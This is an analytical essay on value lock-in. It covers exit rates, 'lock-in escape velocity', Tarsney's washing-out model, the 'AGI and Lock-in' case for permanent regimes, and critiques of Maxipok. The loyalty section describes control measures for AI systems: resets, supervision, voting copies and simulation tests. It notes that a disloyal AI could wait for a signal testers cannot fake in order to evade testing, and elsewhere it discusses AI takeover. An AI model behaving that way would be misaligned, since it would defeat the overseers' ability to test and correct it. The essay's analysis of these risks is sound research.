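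Whether a market has made a mistake and how long the outcome will last are separate questions. In the 1983 paper, Arthur mentions that some early clocks, including one installed in Florence cathedral in 1433, had hands that turned anticlockwise, and dates the end of this convention to about 1550. The clockwise convention has outlasted most governments, and it does no harm that would give anyone a reason to change it. But the landlord example suggests that harmful outcomes should end sooner than harmless ones if somebody controls an alternative and can reward people for switching. Nobody would be in that position under a government that had eliminated every rival.

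### When switching becomes worth its cost

People leave a path-dependent state when they can gain more than they lose by leaving. Anyone with a computer can now change its keyboard layout in seconds, so the main obstacle is retraining. Suppose Dvorak is 3% faster, and someone types for an hour a day, 250 days a year. Switching would save them about seven hours a year, so they would need about fourteen years to make up for a hundred hours of retraining. It makes sense for them to stay with QWERTY. If a new keyboard doubled typing speed, they would make up those hours in less than a year, and people would probably soon stop using QWERTY.

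Some people use "value lock-in" for values that are merely slow to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population whose AI assistants pull users back towards their past values as social conditions change. Each assistant updates its picture of its user at a rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed *v* and everyone's values move together, the model's equations imply that those values trail conditions by *v*(1 + α/λ)/*w*, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and *w* is how quickly people learn from their surroundings. The delay might do serious harm, but it disappears if conditions stop changing. The assistants retain the old values permanently only if λ is zero.

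### Exit rates

The exit rate, the chance per year that a state of society ends, lets us compare all these cases. If the exit rate stays constant at *h*, the chance that the state lasts *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. The state has an even chance of ending within about 0.69/*h* years, which is its half-life.

| Exit rate per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
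|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 4 in 100,000 | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 90% | Practically none |
| 7 in 10 million | About a million years | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 99.999% | 99% |

A regime with a 1% annual exit rate would seem fairly secure to the people living under it. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, that rate would have to be about 14,000 times lower.

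Even a million years may be brief for this purpose. In the earlier example of a world government that makes the future 5% less valuable, forming the government was the worse choice only if its controls lasted for more than a fifth of civilisation's lifetime. If that lifetime is 500 million years, a fifth of it is 100 million years, which is how long the controls would last on average with a constant exit rate of about 1 in 100 million a year. A regime with a half-life of a million years would last, on average, for only about 0.3% of civilisation's lifetime.

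We can't learn much from history about exit rates this low. An institution with an annual exit rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 78% chance of surviving for 250 years, and one with a rate of 1 in a million has a 99.98% chance. An institution that has survived for 250 years could therefore easily be of either kind, although the first kind will probably be gone within a millennium and the second could outlast our species.

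### Falling exit rates and "lock-in escape velocity"

So far the exit rate has been constant, which makes an end certain eventually. If a state has a 5% risk of ending in each period, its chance of survival falls below one half after fourteen periods and to about 0.6% after a hundred. But suppose the risk starts at 5% and halves each period, to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The risks add up to 10%, so the chance that the state ever ends is at most 10%, and the chance that it lasts forever is about 90%.

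A state has some chance of lasting forever only if its risks of ending in each future period add up to a finite total. Risks that keep falling may still not do so. If the risk is 5% in the first period, half of 5% in the second, a third of 5% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and the state is certain to end. Even so, more than half a million periods would pass before its chance of survival fell to one half.

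In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how rulers could lower their exit rate. In his example, the leaders of a world government can at first be confident of staying in power for only ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they can rule for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return might then come long before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely.

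The argument works even if the rulers' chance of surviving the next spell in power never improves. Suppose the first spell lasts ten years, each later one is twice as long as the one before, and each carries a 5% risk of failure. Seventeen spells would last 1.3 million years, and the regime would have a 42% chance of completing them all. It would still be certain to fall eventually, but its exit rate would halve with every spell. The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. If it were 20% per spell, the regime would have only about a 2% chance of lasting as long.

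Rulers have always had reasons to turn a little power into more, and they have usually failed to keep it. MacAskill gives the example of Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, which Elizabeth I outlawed a few years later. He expects future rulers to do better because technology could stop death, rebellion and error from threatening their plans. But there might be some risks that rulers can't reduce below a certain level. Suppose unforeseen disasters always have a one in a million chance per year of bringing the regime down. If each spell in power is twice as long as the last, the risk stays low for the first dozen spells, but the seventeenth would last about 655,000 years, with a 48% risk of disaster.

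MacAskill thinks the American founders might have reached escape velocity without knowing it. Their liberal values have survived for about 250 years in modified form. If the United States developed superintelligence first, and AI-enforced institutions then preserved those values, the founders would have steered the far future in a direction they wanted. Until then, nobody could tell from the Constitution's survival whether they had succeeded.

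### The objection that effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything we do now could make a predictable difference in a million years, because countless later events would overwhelm the effects of our actions and make them "wash out". The philosopher G. E. Moore similarly wrote in 1903 that no one guided by a rational view of consequences would rely on forecasts beyond a few centuries. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert predictions declined towards chance even at about five years out, although it remained significantly above chance in his data.

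Both examples come from the notes to Tarsney (2023), *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, which turns the objection into a model. Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work on preventing an existential catastrophe would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by an assumed 2 in 100 trillion. The benefit could be enormous, but later events may cancel the difference that the money made. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" (Global Priorities Institute, *Summary*). Some are negative, such as a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation after all. Others are positive and bring about the good outcome even if nobody spent the money, such as another intelligent species evolving after humans die out.

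If civilisation is worth *v*(*t*) per year at time *t*, and nullifying events occur at a constant rate *r*, the expected value of spending the money on prevention is

*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*.

To match 10,000 years of healthy life, the integral must reach 10,000/*p*, or 5 × 10¹⁷ years. If ten billion people live in good health on Earth indefinitely, the integral is 10¹⁰/*r*, so *r* must be below 2 in 100 million, or one nullifying event every 50 million years. If people spread through space at a steady speed, *r* can be much higher, because the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. For that case, Tarsney finds that prevention does better when *r* is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. If *v*(*t*) grows exactly as the cube of time, the integral is proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so halving the rate of nullifying events makes the future sixteen times as valuable.

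Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. For others, the case for it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

Tarsney uses existential risk because it is relatively easy to quantify, but he intends the model to cover lasting improvements in political institutions and moral values too. Positive events are especially important for these improvements. If a good law would otherwise have passed thirty years later, passing it now makes only a thirty-year difference, even if it stays in force forever. Lasting influence therefore requires both a low exit rate and a state that would not have come about anyway.

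This is one of three conditions that MacAskill sets for an effect to escape the objection. The effect must be contingent, meaning it could easily not have happened. It must last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and it must predictably change how good we should expect the distant future to be. The law in the example fails the first condition, and QWERTY will almost certainly fail the second. Tarsney's example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, and that it would not have been there otherwise, but burying it makes the future no better or worse.

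People who doubt that present events can affect the distant future often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. MacAskill argues that they can't consistently extend the exception to a takeover by AI. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so preventing the takeover would mostly change what kind of civilisation exists. Anyone who thinks that change has long-term value already believes that present events can affect the quality of the distant future. This is a good argument against sceptics who want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the far future, but it doesn't apply to those who want to prevent it only for the sake of people alive today.

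He also denies that a turbulent past implies a turbulent future. A ball on a roulette wheel moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that history might settle down, but not that it will. In Arthur's model, the random walk settles under increasing returns but keeps moving under diminishing returns. Someone who saw only the first few steps could not tell which kind of returns the market had.

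The effects of a change can last without lock-in. Suppose, as Tarsney does in a note, that the quality of a society's values follows an unbiased random walk, getting better or worse by one step with equal probability. If reformers raise it from +2 to +3, it won't stay there, and after a few centuries it could be almost anywhere, which makes their influence impossible to see. But its expected level stays one step higher than it would have been without them, unless something also pulls values back towards an average. A pull of 1% a year would halve the expected improvement about every 69 years.

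### A difference of kind or of degree

Exit rates support MacAskill's view that lock-in differs from other persistent path dependence only in degree. A regime doesn't change in kind when its half-life passes a thousand years, or a million. MacAskill also treats the fixing of the future as a matter of degree. He expects the variance in the future's value (how widely its possible values are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

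There is an exact mathematical boundary between states that have some chance of lasting forever and states that have none, but it is a poor way to separate lock-in from temporary path dependence. A regime whose risk of ending falls over time may last for half a million periods even if it is certain to end, and civilisation may not have unlimited time in which to test the difference. Nor could any amount of past evidence show which side of the boundary a regime was on.

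A more useful boundary depends on what would end a state of affairs. QWERTY can survive a rival that is 3% better but probably not one that is twice as good, because people are more likely to switch when they have more to gain. The machines enforcing the permanent constitution would keep it in place however much misery it caused. This looks like a difference in kind, because the harm done by staying makes exit more likely only in the case of QWERTY.

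This boundary identifies states that can correct themselves, however long they last. A tyrant who ignores every complaint may rule only briefly, because he could die next year. The thoughtful society that has heard every argument may keep its laws for a billion years, even though it would change them if someone found better ones.

Even this distinction is less sharp in practice. If amending a constitution required the consent of every living person, people could in principle repeal a clause as soon as it began to hurt them, but among eight billion people at least one would always refuse.

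## Whether anything could be held fixed indefinitely

No political order has lasted even ten thousand years. That is weak evidence about the future if regimes have ended for reasons that new technology could remove. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such technology could remove the main ones, which are foreign intervention, death, technological change and revolt.

### Why regimes have ended

Foreigners have ended some regimes and changed others, but a world government would have no foreigners to fear or envy. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Foreigners can also cause change without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The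 economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier.

Researchers disagree about how much leaders' deaths contribute to political change. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when the paper cited it, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because Sandberg's figure is about how long dictators hold office, and coups and wars remove many of them before they die of old age. Caplan's claim is about parties that kept power after their leaders died and then changed course under new leaders.

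Sandberg's figure also suggests that removing one cause of a dictatorship's end would prolong it only a little. Suppose that coups, wars and other misfortunes end 5% of dictatorships each year, and that ageing ends another 1.25%. The average reign is then 16 years. Without ageing it would be 20, because the other dangers remain. To last a million years, a regime would have to deal with every danger.

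New technology has often changed people's values. Farming brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchical government, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Printing helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. The changes might stop threatening a regime sooner if it were so far ahead of its rivals that no invention could help them catch up.

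Revolts succeed when the army or police join them or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. A regime could replace the soldiers and police who might defect with machines that obey it, and with a large enough advantage in force it would defeat everyone else.

The paper doesn't claim that its list is complete. No regime has lasted ten thousand years, so there may be slower causes that historians have never had a chance to observe.

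### Storing values without loss

A regime that wants to preserve its values must first record them in enough detail for its successors to apply them. Writing does this badly because readers can't ask follow-up questions. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about technologies they never imagined. An AGI that had studied the founders' views could answer such questions, as could a detailed computer emulation of a founder's brain, and either could be stored as a digital file.

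Such a file need not degrade. An institution can keep several copies and regularly reset each bit to the value most copies have. Suppose random faults corrupt 1% of the bits in every copy each year, and the institution corrects them annually. With three copies, the chance that a particular bit comes out wrong is about 3 in 10,000 a year. With 41 copies, it is about 2 in 10³¹. A file of a quadrillion bits would have roughly a 1 in 4,500 chance of even one such error in a trillion years. More efficient codes can achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

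This calculation assumes that faults occur independently. A meteorite that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the copies need to be far apart. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate effort could then destroy them all. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this part of its argument as solid, and its critics' main objections are not about storage.

### Keeping an institution loyal

The AI systems that run the institution must also have the goals set out in the file, and keep them. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. According to the paper, enough time and money would nevertheless probably solve this, because a regime seeking permanence would face an easier problem than companies competing to build the most capable AI. The regime would need only human-level AI. It could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and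 expensive, and its engineers could inspect them for as long as they liked. The founders might also accept small errors in the systems' goals, since their alternative would be to trust many generations of descendants.

According to the paper, if nobody solves the problem, AI systems with unintended goals will probably end up ruling the world. Failure at this step would therefore not guarantee that human politics will continue as before.

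Systems that start out loyal may still change. Error correction can repair faulty bits, but it can't prevent changes that come from a system working as it should. An AI that governs a country has to learn new facts and adapt to new situations. Humans seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can alter. If AGI stores its values in a similar way, some of what it learns may change them.

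The paper proposes other safeguards besides the comparison with an original version described earlier. The institution could reset most of its systems frequently, so that none accumulates much experience. Systems that need long experience, such as researchers, could work under supervisors that know less and must approve every new design. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original, brief each one differently, and let them discuss it or vote.

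Voting works very well against random changes. If each of 101 copies has an independent 10% chance of going astray, the chance that a majority does so is practically zero. But the similarity that helps the copies correct accidental errors also exposes them to arguments that exploit a weakness they all share. If they all hear a mistaken argument that has an independent 60% chance of persuading each one, a majority will accept it about 98% of the time, and adding more copies makes this more likely.

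To guard against such arguments, the institution could show a fair summary of its experienced systems' conclusions to less informed versions. If the less informed versions rejected those conclusions, the institution could discard the conclusions and train simple systems to recognise the arguments for them and prevent anyone from encountering those arguments again. This would also exclude genuine discoveries. Most Europeans in 1700 would have rejected a fair summary of modern views on marriage, but that doesn't show the modern views are wrong.

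A regime that wants only to preserve its rules could accept this drawback. It is more serious for a regime founded to make people happy, because if nobody may investigate what happiness is, the regime might produce the wrong thing for a million years. It also might not recognise a dangerous argument. A proposal to produce happiness more efficiently, for example, might look like ordinary engineering but replace happiness with something easier to produce. The paper's most extreme remedy is to halt technological and social change altogether, so that nobody ever has to apply the old values to a new situation.

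People can test digital systems in simulation, which is an advantage over human institutions. About four million simulated years without a failure would be reasonable evidence that a regime's half-life was at least a million years, and many simulations could run in parallel. But this is evidence only about situations that the testers can produce. A disloyal system might wait to act until it saw a signal that they cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. To detect such a plan in advance, they would need to read the system's intentions from its internal workings. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution willing to devote enough resources to this could eventually develop systems transparent enough to be read in this way.

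### Surviving disasters and enemies

The last part of the argument concerns threats from outside. It assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it.

Ord's *The Precipice* estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving such disasters for a million years. A civilisation of machines should have a much better chance. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants. Machines don't need food, and they could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared.

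To deal with human enemies, the institution could assign an AI observer to every person. Computer hardware that rented for about $10 an hour in 2022 probably had processing power similar to or greater than a human brain's, according to the paper. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about $7 trillion a year, which a much richer world could easily afford.

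According to the paper, so much surveillance would probably not be necessary. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival military power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. The paper treats cyberattacks as the greatest uncertainty here, because a single hack might do more damage in a highly centralised world than in one with many independent governments.

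### How long, and how confidently

*AGI and Lock-in* claims with particular confidence that people could build a civilisation on Earth that stayed stable for millions of years, since it could give up growth and new technology. Staying stable for a trillion years would be harder, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years. The regime would have to develop space travel, and it might then meet aliens or unforeseen physical events. The paper describes a society that is stable for a trillion years as more likely than not to be possible if aliens don't interfere. It says the arguments support a probability of at least 20%.

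The paper describes making the AI systems loyal, and keeping them loyal, as the least certain part of the argument. It identifies no credible, specific objection to total stability, but it also has no argument that rules out every source of drift. This is a reasonable basis for taking permanent rule seriously, but a weaker one for predicting that it would last a trillion years, because a source of drift could be too slow for anyone to have noticed.

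The claim about millions of years also depends heavily on what the regime is willing to give up. A ruler who cares only about enforcing a fixed code could stop all research. A ruler who wants a permanent society that still invents things has to keep values stable while AI systems continue to learn. That is a harder problem, so showing that the first kind of society is possible does little to show that the second is.

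### Other routes to permanence

In an essay for Forethought on persistent path dependence, William MacAskill describes routes to lock-in that don't require a single constitution. One is to design the next generation to hold chosen convictions. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. MacAskill thinks moral progress may depend on the same process, in which case designing successors this way might end it. People who expected to live indefinitely could also modify their own minds to fix their future convictions.

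Lock-in could also happen if territory is easier to defend than to seize. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity there would be no new weapons left to discover, so if defenders had the advantage then, the first division of space might last. A rule of first come, first served would then favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. This all depends on the most advanced technology favouring defenders, and nobody knows whether it will.

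One power might also try to keep everyone else out of space. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that taking the best orbits and lunar sites would raise rivals' costs by only 5–7%. A system of orbiting interceptors that shot down rockets as they launched would cost about $150–390 billion, which the United States could afford. But rivals might launch too many rockets to stop, destroy the interceptors, or threaten war on Earth. Stone et al. give forcible exclusion about a 5% chance of leading to complete domination and about an 85% chance of giving the first mover a big lead that rivals could still recover from.

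These estimates make one path to world dominance look difficult. They are less relevant to a permanent division of territory, because several powers could reach space and each hold whatever it settled first.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value. The estimate covers all these routes, as well as extinction and AI takeover, and is his own judgement rather than a calculation from each route. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely outcomes are spread, so losing a third of it would narrow that spread by only about 18%. Even if he is right, most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be would remain in 2100.

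### Decay and alien rivals

Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but its values often change too, and Hanson says it "consistently rots". He also doubts that AGI will have its values in a separate module that learning doesn't change.

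Firms and nations consist of people with aims of their own, and new people continually replace the old ones. An institution run by copies of one loyal system would have neither problem, so software is a better comparison. A program from 1985 can still have the same code, but it may no longer run because people have replaced the machines and operating systems it was written for. When programmers update it for new ones, they often change what it does.

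A regime could prevent this kind of decay by keeping the old machines in production and forbidding new ones. But if it wanted continued progress, it would have to keep revising its AI systems, and each revision might change their values. Hanson's objection is therefore serious for a society that hopes to grow and learn forever, but much less so for one willing to stagnate. The paper accepts that there may be no separate module, which is why it relies on resets, supervision and testing.

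Hanson's other objection is that any power ruling Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* largely agrees, though it expects first contact to be billions of years away, and it considers aliens the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable order. If civilisation could otherwise have lasted a trillion years, a regime that aliens ended after a billion would have ruled for only a thousandth of that time.

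Contact with aliens might not end the regime, because they might be unable to take territory it had already settled. They would also have limited time to try, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have made it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. A single power that controlled such a group of galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again.

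### Would every society end up in the same place?

Lock-in requires that an outcome be stable and that the future could have turned out differently. Some people may expect the same long-run outcome whatever happens now. Humanity might be almost certain to die out within a million years, or competition might favour whatever values lead to the most reproduction. Others may expect human choices to remain unpredictable forever, so that nothing becomes fixed.

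The paper gives an argument against expecting endless change. If society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it would never leave, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years and would almost certainly do so within ten thousand. Society could avoid this only if the yearly chance fell towards zero. If it fell because society had become reliably resistant to permanent regimes, that resistance would itself be a stable feature of the world. But the chance need not be constant, and it could be zero if no feature of society can be made permanent, so this argument can't replace the case that lock-in is feasible.

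If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, societies that reflect for long enough may instead converge by discovering those facts and acting on them. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that philosophically ambitious institutions might converge in this way from many different starting points. Its claim that people could stabilise a wide variety of values would then hold only for institutions that refused to pursue certain philosophical questions.

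In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that reflection leads everyone to the same values. First, there may be no uniquely correct way to work out what someone would want after ideal reflection, and different procedures could give different answers. Second, even if there are moral facts, people who learn them may not be motivated to act on them. For example, an AI might tell someone that more reflection would lead them to value a particular crystalline structure above everything else. They would still not value it, and could reasonably ask why they should go through that reflection.

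Convergence remains possible despite these arguments. Different procedures might happen to give the same answer, and people might come to care about moral facts once they understood them properly. But convergence has to overcome both obstacles, and it also requires societies to reflect in the first place. If a dictator's AI advisers correctly predicted that he would give up his desire for revenge after ten years of honest reflection, he could decide not to start.

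## Why lock-in is treated as a risk separate from the worth of what is fixed

Most writers on lock-in treat permanence as a danger separate from injustice, although few people would object to a good law because it lasts. Machines that could enforce an unjust constitution for a million years could do the same for a just one. But these writers think people can often recognise permanence before they agree on what is just, and that the two dangers call for different remedies.

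### Four cases

Suppose a world government must choose between a law that guarantees freedom of religion and one that makes everyone worship a single god. Voters might be able to repeal the chosen law, or machines might enforce it indefinitely. Assuming religious freedom is the better law, there are four cases, because the government could choose the better or the worse law, and either could be repealable or locked in.

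| | Open to change | Locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Good law | Religious freedom that voters can repeal | Religious freedom that machines enforce indefinitely |
| Bad law | Compulsory worship that voters can repeal | Compulsory worship that machines enforce indefinitely |

Suppose a year under religious freedom is worth 100, a year under compulsory worship is worth 60, and civilisation lasts 500 million years. If voters repeal compulsory worship after the first thousand years and never bring it back, the average year is worth 99.99992. If machines keep it in force for all 500 million years, the average is 60. Both societies start with the same law, but it does 500,000 times as much harm when it is locked in.

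Locking in the good law has the opposite effect. If voters would otherwise bring back compulsory worship often enough that it was in force half the time, the average year would be worth 80. Machines that enforced religious freedom would raise that to 100. Lock-in can therefore make the average year better or worse, and we can't tell whether a law's permanence is good or bad just from knowing that the law is permanent.

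### Lock-in and existential catastrophe

Existential catastrophe, by contrast, is bad by definition. Short of extinction, it means losing the potential for what *Beyond Existential Risk* calls "desirable future development", so anyone who applies the term must decide what is desirable. Of the four cases, only compulsory worship enforced by machines could qualify, and only if it drastically reduced that potential.

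People with different moral views can disagree completely about whether a world is a dystopia but still agree on whether it is locked in. The EA Forum's wiki entry on dystopia describes a world in which everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Most people would be delighted with it, but a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a dystopia because a world designed to produce happiness could contain enormously more.

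Identifying lock-in also requires a value judgement, because the definition refers to an "important" feature of the future. Someone who thought religion trivial might not care whether a creed became permanent. But this judgement is much weaker than the one needed to identify a catastrophe, because a Catholic and an atheist can agree that religion is important while disagreeing about which beliefs are true.

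Ord's three kinds of unrecoverable dystopia all lock in something bad, but they differ in what keeps people there. For the undesired dystopia, which nobody wants, the EA Forum entry gives an example from the writer Scott Alexander. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys for fear of the others.

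George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts an enforced dystopia, and the entry suggests that North Korea may be a stable local example. Bostrom imagined a desired dystopia, a society that hands over more and more of its activity to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. It might have brilliant science and a booming economy, and its inhabitants might insist that their lives were worth living, but nobody in it would feel anything.

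These dystopias would need different remedies. Alexander's citizens need a way to all stop at the same time, and Orwell's need to defeat the people in charge. Neither remedy would help in the desired dystopia, because nobody there wants to leave.

The same mechanisms could preserve something good. If Alexander's first rule were that nobody may own slaves, his second rule would protect it just as firmly, even if every citizen secretly wanted a slave. A small group could force religious tolerance on a population of zealots. People who want the world they already have may be right. We can therefore study how a society might become locked in without first deciding whether its laws are good.

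### The argument for a separate category

The case for treating lock-in as a distinct danger has four premises:

1. People who fix values or institutions indefinitely may be wrong about which ones are best.
2. Once a mistake is locked in, nobody is likely to correct it.
3. People can often tell that a decision will be permanent before they know whether it is right.
4. Some remedies work on the permanence itself, whatever the decision is about.

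The first premise is easy to accept because many past societies approved of slavery, and their members were often as confident in their values as people are today.

Ord said in an interview with Andy Fitch that humanity has mostly learned by trial and error. Failures provide evidence about what went wrong, and in politics they also give people the will to change things, because everyone can see how bad the situation has become. Humanity cannot try again after an existential catastrophe. People in a locked-in dystopia might have plenty of evidence and a strong desire for change but be unable to act on either.

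Ord also warned that institutions that believe they must never fail even once may become too protective. They could then diminish humanity's potential in a different way, perhaps irreversibly, without anyone noticing.

The division of space illustrates the third premise. A libertarian might want to give each star system to whoever reaches it first, while a socialist might want equal shares for everyone. Even if they never agree on which is fairer, both can ask whether anyone could take a star system from its first owners, which is a question about physics and military technology. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that this may be impossible. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit targets light years away, while defenders could surround themselves with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, the libertarian and the socialist both have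 reason to regard the first division as permanent.

People who agree on this point may still want different policies. A country that expects to reach the stars first may see a permanent first-come-first-served rule as a good reason to hurry. The third premise is more useful to people who don't know whose values will prevail, or who doubt their own.

### Delaying lock-in and improving it

The ordinary remedy for a bad law is to persuade people to repeal it. This works only while repeal is possible, so people who fear lock-in have to act before it happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways to do so: changing when lock-in happens and improving what becomes locked in.

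Governments could delay lock-in by agreeing to limit the computing power available for AI, or by temporarily banning anyone from acquiring territory in space. They could also make major treaties expire unless the parties reauthorise them. None of these measures requires agreement on how AI should behave, who should own that territory, or what the final treaty should contain.

Delay is harmful if it leaves people exposed to some other danger. Suppose a permanent settlement would end an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and governments postpone it for ten years. The extra risk is about 1%, so the delay is worthwhile only if it makes the eventual settlement at least 1% better. Speeding up irreversible decisions could also make sense for a generation that had good reason to expect less trustworthy successors, but dictators and zealots usually think they are in this position too.

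People could try to improve lock-in by preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. They could also encourage moral debate before any permanent decision, and keep ideologues and potential dictators from designing lasting institutions.

These proposals need more agreement about values than delay does. To keep ideologues out, for example, someone has to decide who is an ideologue. The fourth premise therefore fits delay better than improvement, though many people who disagree about the final outcome could still agree to distribute power more widely. The two approaches also overlap, because moral debate takes time.

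### Why preventing catastrophe may not be enough

If every lock-in worth worrying about were an existential catastrophe, people who care about the long-term future could simply try to prevent existential catastrophes. Bostrom recommended something close to this with Maxipok, the rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that following this rule can lead people to miss good opportunities and sometimes to do harm.

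Their argument uses a formula that divides an action's effect into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let *K* be the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 refers to a baseline in which one wastes the time or money available, and 1 refers to the action. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action changes the expected value of the future by

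*P*₁*K*₁ − *P*₀*K*₀ = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The term with (*P*₁ − *P*₀) is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term with (*K*₁ − *K*₀) is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe.

In the earlier example of a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but causes a permanent loss of 5%, *P*₀ is 0.99, *K*₀ is 100, *P*₁ is 1 and *K*₁ is 95.

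| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | (1 − 0.99) × 100 | +1 |
| Trajectory impact | 1 × (95 − 100) | −5 |
| Total | | −4 |

Maxipok counts only the gain of 1, so it recommends forming the world government despite the net loss. Forming the government would be the better choice only if the extinction risk exceeded 5%.

The division between existential impact and trajectory impact is partly a convention. If we valued the extra chance of survival at 95 instead of 100, because the survivors would live under the world government, the existential impact would be 0.95 and the trajectory impact −4.95. The total would still be −4, so the recommendation doesn't depend on how we divide it.

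#### Are most futures either excellent or worthless?

Maxipok would give good advice if trajectory impacts were always small. MacAskill and Assadi think its defenders need "Dichotomy", the assumption that almost all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that no action can produce anything in between. A permanent loss of 5% would then hardly ever be possible.

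One of the three reasons they consider for believing this is that any civilisation good enough to survive will eventually become nearly ideal, which would require strong moral convergence.

Value may also have an upper limit. Many people would feel that a world was already close to the best possible if it had a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth that was a natural paradise. If so, most surviving civilisations might come close to the limit, and the differences in value between them would be small. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness seems to have no similar limit. A solar system full of beings in agony would be much worse if it were ten times as large, so bad futures would still vary greatly. Someone who capped goodness but not badness might conclude that human survival was bad in expectation, because there are roughly 10²² star systems within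 reach, and even a minuscule chance that somebody would fill them with suffering could outweigh everything good.

The remaining reason is that the best uses of resources may be enormously better than nearly all others. A future that missed them would then be almost worthless by comparison, however pleasant it seemed. To test this, MacAskill and Assadi ask you to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble. The gamble has a 0.1% chance of giving you ten years of the best experience possible for any being, and otherwise gives you ten years with no net happiness or suffering. The gamble is the better choice if the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best you have had. Most people would probably take the guaranteed ten years. But human intuitions may be a poor guide to experiences no human has had, and MacAskill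 and Assadi remain undecided.

They argue that different groups may control different parts of space, even if the best uses of it are vastly better than the others. Suppose the groups that use resources in the best way own 30% of space and everything else is practically worthless. The future is then worth 30 out of 100. Raising their share to 31% adds 1 point, while removing a 1% risk of extinction adds 0.3. The change in ownership is therefore more than three times as valuable, even though it prevents no catastrophe.

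A division among thousands of independent groups would make the total predictable again, but it would not satisfy Dichotomy. If each of 10,000 groups had a 30% chance of using its equal share well, the future would almost certainly be worth between 28 and 32, provided humanity survived. The possible values would then form two narrow clusters, one at zero and one near 30. But a treaty or a moral movement that raised every group's chance to 40% would move the upper cluster to 40, and Dichotomy requires that no action can have such an effect.

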